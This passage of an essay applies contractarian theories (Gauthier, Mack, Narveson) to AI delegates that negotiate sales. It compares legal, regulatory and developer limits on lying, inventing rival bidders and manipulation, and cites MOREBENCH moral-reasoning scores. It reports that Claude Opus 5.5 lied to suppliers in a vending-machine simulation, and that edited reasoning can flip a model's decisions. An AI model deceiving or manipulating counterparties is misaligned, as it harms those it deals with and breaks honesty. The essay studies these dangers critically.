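### Could a model run the test?

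A delegate can easily do the subtraction if it has the figures, but before a deal it seldom knows what B would have paid elsewhere or who else would have approached her. It could also choose whichever absent party and length of absence let its principal pass the test.

A marketplace could apply the absence test better after the deal if both sides used delegates. *HANSARD* proposes replaying a recorded episode with chosen agents switched off. Similarly, a marketplace could remove A's listing, reset B's delegate and let it shop again, much as Anthropic estimated what a stronger negotiator was worth by running Project Deal several times. This wouldn't work with a human buyer, who can't be reset, and the marketplace would still have to choose whom to remove.

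*MOREBENCH* (2025) offers some evidence on whether models can reason in Gauthier's terms. It tests moral reasoning and includes 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories. A model receives a dilemma and the name and definition of a theory, and has to give its reasoning and a decision. According to the definition of "Gauthierian contractarianism", bargainers are rational, care only about themselves, and "negotiate from positions they attained without disadvantaging others".

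That phrase replaces the whole proviso, but it does not mention absence. It is also too broad, since a shopkeeper who wins a rival's customers disadvantages the rival without breaching the proviso. The definition then requires models to judge whether self-interested bargainers would accept an action "given their respective bargaining positions". They could do so without checking how A came to have 50 and B only 10.

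Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for judging the reasoning about each dilemma and weighted them from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for an essential point. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether each response met each criterion. A response scored 100 if it met all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones, and 0 if it met all the undesirable criteria and none of the desirable ones. The model's decisions matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

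The researchers scored both the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering and the answers themselves.

| Theory | Average for reasoning | Average for final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's theory of duty | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Bentham's utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotle's virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

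Gauthier's theory came last on both measures. *MOREBENCH* suggests that models may do better with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how companies train models. The reasoning scores for Gauthier ranged from 27.3 to 72.2, partly because developers of closed models often release only summaries of the reasoning, so the researchers could not always see all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.8 on its reasoning and 67.3 on its final answers.

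All 14 models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The newer models may not be better at this, because scores on the main set of dilemmas barely correlated with scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

The written reasoning seems to affect models' decisions. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced three models' reasoning with an argument by a human expert. When the expert argued for the opposite action, the models changed their decisions in 81 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with at most 10 per cent when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen. A principal who could edit his delegate's reasoning might likewise change its decision by inserting a persuasive argument for keeping stolen goods.

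None of this measures how a model bargains, because the models had nothing to win, faced no counterparty and had the theory in front of them. A delegate usually has instructions to get a good price. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly reasoned about price-fixing and decided against it, but still lied to its suppliers. Researchers could test whether a delegate applies the absence test by having it sell the same car many times, varying only what B could get elsewhere. A delegate that followed the test might charge 95 when B had no other seller, but it would not lie to get 95 when B could have bought an equally good car for 85.

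## Stricter limits on what a delegate may bring or do

A delegate that followed the absence test could still charge B 95 for the car if B had no other seller, because the test only compares buying at that price with not buying. A stricter limit could compare that price with the price in an honest sale, or forbid the lie whatever the price.

### The deal that informed parties would reach

The informed-deal baseline is what each side would get if both knew all the relevant facts and reasoned perfectly. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose something close to it as a target for AI systems in general. They describe a contract as an agreement, "free from deception, manipulation or coercion", that self-interested parties join because each expects to do better than with the best alternative. Ideally, its terms are the ones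 rational parties would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time.

One way to calculate those terms is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. If A sells the car at a price p, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p). It is 175 at a price of 95 and peaks at 400 at a price of 80, which is also the price under Gauthier's rule. Under the informed-deal baseline, B is therefore owed 15 back, whether A's delegate invented a rival bidder or worked out B's limit from her behaviour. For the car with the failing gearbox, the informed price is 65, so B is again owed 15, rather than just the 10 she could claim under the proviso.

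Perfect information is less help when the delegate has changed what B wants. After weeks of messages, she values the car at 130 and pays 120. The informed price is now 95, so she has overpaid by 25. But the informed price was 80 before the messages, and A may keep the extra 15. Levine and colleagues' manipulation condition would prevent this only if we could say which of the messages were manipulative.

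According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier himself counted only "non-tuistic" preferences, meaning those that do not concern other people's interests. This would exclude the wish of Manny's children to serve their father, and any guilt B feels about disappointing A's children. The encyclopedia cites Dimock's warning that if concern for others counts in the bargain, people can be exploited for it. Women are especially vulnerable, because most cultures train girls to put other people first. It also cites Hubin's objection that people will not keep a bargain that ignores much of what they care about. Gauthier's restriction would not exclude B's new desire for the car either, since she wants the admiration for herself.

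Full information does not correct for robbery. Levine and colleagues measure gains from a "non-cooperative baseline". If A holds 50 and B holds 10 because A robbed B, the split of 100 that maximizes the product of their gains gives A 70 and B 30. Even if both know all about the robbery, that knowledge does not change what each will have if the talks fail.

Since the ideal deal usually takes too much effort to work out, Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system choose among shortcuts. It might simulate the negotiation, imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a stored rule. In one version, the system picks the method with the highest expected product of gains minus the cost of using the method. Taken literally, this formula would make a delegate far too diligent. If a rough method led to a price of 95 and a careful one to 80, the product would rise by 225, so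 the delegate could spend up to 225 more on the careful method to divide a surplus of 40. Taking the square root of the product first would reduce that figure to about 7. For a sale this small, a stored rule such as "never invent a bidder" makes more sense than a simulated negotiation.

### Mack's self-ownership proviso

The philosopher Eric Mack proposes a proviso that protects people's ability to act instead of guaranteeing them a price. *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (Mack, 1995) presumes that each person has strong moral claims over her own body, talents and energies. *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers, 2021) summarizes Mack's proviso as forbidding people from severely disabling others' "world-interactive powers". It applies to how people acquire and use property, and to whole systems of private property.

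Suppose A buys all the land around B's house and refuses to let her cross it. He has not touched her, but she can no longer do much with her talents or energies. If he gains nothing from trapping her, he breaches Mack's proviso but not Gauthier's, because only Gauthier's requires that the wrongdoer gain.

Mack can also condemn Manny, who stunted his children so that they would want only to serve him. Unlike Gauthier, Mack presumes the children's claims over their talents from the outset, so their being content does not matter.

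Mack's proviso matters little in an ordinary sale. A buyer who loses 15 to an invented bidder can still earn a living and buy from other people. The proviso would matter more if one company's delegates handled nearly every purchase in a town and the company refused to deal with B's shop. The company might gain nothing by excluding her, and so pass Gauthier's test, while leaving her with almost no customers.

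We would still need to decide how many customers B should have had. Mack warns against using particular features of the natural world as the standard of comparison, but Rodgers argues that Mack cannot avoid relying on how the unowned world would have responded to people's efforts. An online marketplace has no unowned state to compare it with. The company could say that B's online customers exist only because it built the marketplace, and B could reply that those customers would otherwise have walked into her shop.

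*The self-ownership proviso: A critique* (2018) rejects the argument at an earlier step by arguing that self-ownership cannot justify Mack's proviso. The proviso attracts libertarians because it seems to let them avoid the harshest results of unlimited property rights without abandoning their theory. If the critique is right, someone who wants to protect B's shop needs a different reason.

### A proviso that people agree to

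Jan Narveson presumes no rights. He treats the proviso as something people would agree to, whereas Gauthier used it to fix the position from which they bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Narveson's two reasons for accepting morality: other people can prey on us, and we can all gain by cooperating. According to the encyclopedia, the result is libertarianism when the first reason dominates.

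This makes the proviso easier to extend. If the absence test allows inventing a bidder, Gauthier cannot make the proviso forbid it without changing the test. On Narveson's approach, people who fear such lies can add a ban on them to the agreement. They could also ban snooping or require sellers to disclose defects.

But people reach this agreement from whatever positions they hold without it. If A robbed B beforehand, A gives up future robberies but keeps the 20.

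### Gauthier's 2013 revision

Gauthier's 2013 rule, maximin proportionate gain, replaces bargaining with a calculation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, each party has a cooperative minimum, the payoff that includes none of the benefits of cooperation, and a cooperative maximum, which includes all of them. The difference is the party's potential gain, and the fraction of it that the party receives is its proportionate gain. The rule makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

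In the car sale, the revised rule still gives a price of 80, because each side then receives half of its potential gain of 40.

Gauthier changed his account of how the parties reason. In 1986 they wanted as much as possible for themselves and accepted limits because doing so benefited them, but in 2013 they are cooperators, or "Pareto-optimizers", who want terms that waste none of the possible gains. A cooperator has no reason to invent a bidder. If A is a cooperator and his delegate discovers B's limit, A will use it to work out that the price should be 80.

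A more selfish A may not want to reason this way. According to the encyclopedia, Gauthier gives the parties no motive beyond self-interest, only a different conception of rational action, and his cooperators "do not want to leave the additional benefits of cooperation on the table". A sale at 95 leaves no benefits on the table, since it produces the same surplus of 40 as a sale at 80, and it gives A 35 of that surplus instead of 20. To persuade A to accept 20, Gauthier needs to give him a reason to care about the smallest proportionate gain as well as about waste.

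Gauthier's revised rule for sharing depends on the proviso, or on something like it, as much as his old one did. The 20 that A stole from B is not a benefit of cooperation, so the definition of the cooperative minimum does not remove it. A's minimum is then 50 and B's is 10, and the revised rule gives A 70 of the 100 and B 30. The encyclopedia treats a starting position free of coercion as a separate requirement. It adds that a form of the proviso "may turn out to be beneficial" when the parties know their own strengths.

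### Contract law

Courts already limit what people may do to get an agreement. In the United States, the standard summary of contract law is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1981. Under it, a person can cancel a contract if she agreed because of a false statement that was fraudulent or material, and she was justified in relying on it.

The lie about the gearbox plainly qualifies. B could return the car and recover her 80. Many American courts would instead let her keep it and claim the difference in value between the car as described and the car she received, which is 30 if the market values it as she does. She would then be 20 better off than if A had never existed, the same gain she would have made if the gearbox had been sound. The proviso would only have made her as well off as she would have been without A.

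Inventing a rival bidder is a harder case, but it can also be fraud. In *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty* (1976), an Oklahoma appeals court allowed a house buyer to pursue a claim against an estate agent who had done this. Courts are more tolerant of a seller who says he will take nothing below 95 when he would take 61, because experienced negotiators do not expect such statements to be true. Even when the two lies have the same effect on the price, the law treats them differently, depending on whether the buyer had good reason to believe them.

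A seller usually has no duty to volunteer information, but under the *Restatement*, silence counts as a false statement when the seller knows that speaking up would correct a buyer's basic mistake and staying quiet would breach good faith. This rule may cover a hidden fault in a gearbox. It does not require A to reveal the lowest price he would accept or to tell B that his delegate has guessed her limit.

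Duress requires an improper threat that leaves the victim "no reasonable alternative", so B could not cancel merely because the delegate set a ten-minute deadline and kept to it. Undue influence is unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or who has reason to trust the persuader because of their relationship. Late-night messages from a stranger's delegate would rarely count as undue influence. B's own delegate might exert it if the seller paid the delegate's developer a commission and the delegate therefore talked her into paying 120.

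A robbery years earlier does not count as duress in making the present contract. B would have to sue separately for the goods or their value, and she may have missed the deadline for suing.

### Rules for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to do so.

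The last condition exempts most of what a delegate would do to B from the ban. An invented bidder costs her 15, which is unlikely to count as significant. The ban also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that a retailer whose delegate takes 0.05 from each of a million customers has caused significant harm, though the Act sets no threshold. Article 5 does not cover a delegate that infers a buyer's limit from honest conversation.

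Developers' own rules can be stricter because they can apply even where there is no harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" without representing that party's interests. This forbids both lies about the car, even when B still gains from the sale, but lets the delegate keep A's lowest price secret. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include a default rule that the assistant "should not mislead the user". When A's delegate bargains with B, the user is A, so this rule does not protect B.

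Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, lied to its suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. But a developer's rule has an advantage over a legal penalty when lies are hard to detect. If B discovers one invented bidder in ten, a fine would have to exceed 150 to outweigh A's gain of 15. A delegate that refuses to invent bidders protects B even if she would never have discovered the lie.

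### Mediators

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, would intervene earlier, when principals choose their delegates. They treat this choice as a game because how well a delegate does depends on which others it meets. A mediator, such as the marketplace where they trade, could restrict the models and tools available, make some choices cheaper, or recommend a combination.

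In the first example, two principals negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its delegate a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the joint surplus, while the tool makes bargaining more efficient and strengthens the second principal's position.

| What they use | First principal | Second principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
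| Cheap models, with the price tool (their own choice) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool (their choice if the mediator bans it) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both principals would be better off if they used expensive models and no tool, but banning the tool does not lead to that outcome, because each does better by switching to a cheap model. The ban does produce the highest total, but the first principal gets all of the improvement and the second, B, ends up slightly worse off. A mediator that considered only totals would therefore take away the market information that B could use to protect herself.

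Madmon and Tennenholtz also use records of bargaining among 13 language models. If principals chose freely, the only stable result would be for the side that makes the first offer to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other side to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11 per cent, provided the mediator also excluded an outdated Gemini model. With that model available, the principals could settle on a combination worse than the one they would reach without a mediator. Vouchers for following the mediator's recommendations would raise the combined payoff by about 30 per cent and cost about a tenth of the original payoff. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't show which delegates a marketplace should allow today.

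A mediator can also help with the choice between rival standards, which Koons described as a coordination problem. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, both principals need to use the same message format. One format gives them 5 and 3, and the other gives them 3 and 5. Each loses 2 if their formats differ. If a mediator picks a format at random and tells both principals, each gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

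In the car sale, a mediator that maximises the total payoff has no reason to object to the invented bidder, because the surplus is 40 whether the price is 80 or 95. Madmon and Tennenholtz say the mediator could aim for fairness instead, for example by minimising the squared difference between the payoffs, which is 900 at a price of 95 and zero at 80. But this requires comparing one person's utility directly with another's, which Gauthier designed his rule to avoid.

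They also suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off than they would be without one. A principal who gains 35 by lying when there is no mediator would then be entitled to keep gaining 35. The proviso was meant to keep such gains out of the baseline, at least when they came from making others worse off.

### The five cases compared

In every case in the table, B has no other seller. The car costs her 80 in the first case, 95 in the next two and 120 in the fourth. In the last case, A robbed B of 20 before they bargained.

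| Limit | Lie about the gearbox | Invented bidder | Inferred limit | Altered preferences | Coerced holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's proviso | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, by her new preferences | Kept out of the baseline |
| Informed deal | Price should be 65 | Price should be 80 | Price should be 80 | 95 by her new preferences, 80 by her old ones | A may count it |
| Mack's proviso | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it disables her | Violates B's property rights, not the proviso |
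| Narveson's agreement | Forbidden if people agree to ban it | Forbidden if people agree to ban it | Probably allowed | Depends on what they agree | A keeps it if he took it before the agreement |
| Gauthier's 2013 rule | Price should be 65 | Price should be 80 | Price should be 80 | 95 by her new preferences | A may count it unless the proviso is added |
| Contract law | B can cancel or claim damages | Sometimes fraud | Allowed | Usually allowed between strangers | B must sue separately |
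| EU AI Act | Banned if the harm is significant | Banned if the harm is significant | Allowed | Banned if manipulative and the harm is significant | Not covered |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if manipulative | Not covered |
| Mediator | Can exclude delegates that lie | Can exclude delegates that lie | Can restrict tools and data | Can exclude some delegates | Not covered |

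The informed deal and Gauthier's 2013 rule are the only limits that clearly change the price when a delegate has merely inferred B's limit. The original proviso removes the stolen goods from A's baseline, but neither of these does. Correcting both the baseline and the price would require combining the proviso with a rule about the price.

### Do stricter limits assume what they should prove?

Contractarians try to derive morality from reasons that people already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* calls these people's "own reasons", as opposed to reasons that are good from an impartial point of view. If a limit on bargaining depends on a moral premise, a selfish A has no reason of his own to accept it, and the agreement no longer explains where morality comes from.

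Mack's proviso openly depends on such a premise. The informed-deal baseline looks more neutral, but A can ask why he should care what B would have paid if she had known his limit. Contractarians cannot simply reply that hiding the limit was unfair.

Even an equal split may depend on an unstated assumption. If A and B would each have 30 alone and can produce 100 together, any division that gives each more than 30 benefits both. Theorists select 50 each by relying on symmetry, the condition that parties in identical positions must receive equal gains. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality. He concludes that relying on it fatally undermines both Gauthier's theory and theories built on Nash's solution.

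Johanna Thoma, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the other side of this dispute, argued in 2015 that symmetry can be derived without moral assumptions if we correctly understand what contractarians are asking. One argument for symmetry is that Gauthier's imagined bargain has no fixed order of offers and no deadline, so the procedure favours neither party. Any reason A has to expect 60 is then equally a reason for B to expect 60, and they cannot both be right.

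This argument rules out an unequal split that both parties could expect, but it does not establish that they will agree on 50 each. If both hold out for 60 and the talks fail, they end with 30 each, which is just as symmetrical. To reach 50, they also need a reason not to waste the surplus, which Gauthier's Pareto-optimizers have by definition.

The argument also does not apply directly to AI delegates, which may differ in speed, skill and knowledge. Even if Thoma is right about identical bargainers, A could still ask why anyone should judge his sale as if his delegate were no better than B's. Answering that a better delegate ought not to count brings back a moral premise.

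The best reply to the charge of circularity is to separate the agreement that produces a rule from the bargains that the rule governs. In Gauthier's theory, people first choose principles and then apply them to their dealings. The first agreement can therefore produce a ban on lying that limits the later sale of a car without circularity. But selfish people must have a reason to choose the ban.

Gauthier rules out force because people forced into an agreement will not keep it. That reason is weaker against a lie that B will never discover. A better reason to rule out such lies is that a principal who has the stronger delegate today may have the weaker one next year.

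Suppose that without a ban, whoever has the better delegate gains 15 from the other by lying in each deal, and each side spends 3 on checking what the other says. A ban that worked would end both the lies and the checking. If A expects to have the better delegate in a proportion p of his deals, his average result without the ban, compared with his result under it, is

15p − 15(1 − p) − 3 = 30p − 18

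Without the ban, a principal expects to lose unless p, his chance of being ahead, is greater than 0.6. One who expects to be ahead half the time loses 3 per deal, so he has a selfish reason to support the ban. If checking cost 10 instead of 3, even someone who expected to be ahead in four deals out of five would support it. This argument uses Narveson's method, which requires no premise about fairness or equality. It fails for a company that can always afford the best delegate and expects to be ahead nine times out of ten, since that company gains 9 per deal without the ban.

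Legislators and developers do not face this difficulty, because they are not trying to derive morality from self-interest. They can state that lying to a counterparty is wrong and punish it, or train delegates not to lie. This may be enough to protect B, though it does not answer the sceptic Gauthier hoped to persuade.

A will not agree to give up what he has already stolen just because he is uncertain about the future. He does not know who will have the better delegate next year, but he knows that he robbed B and that a rule excluding stolen goods would leave him 20 worse off in their next bargain.
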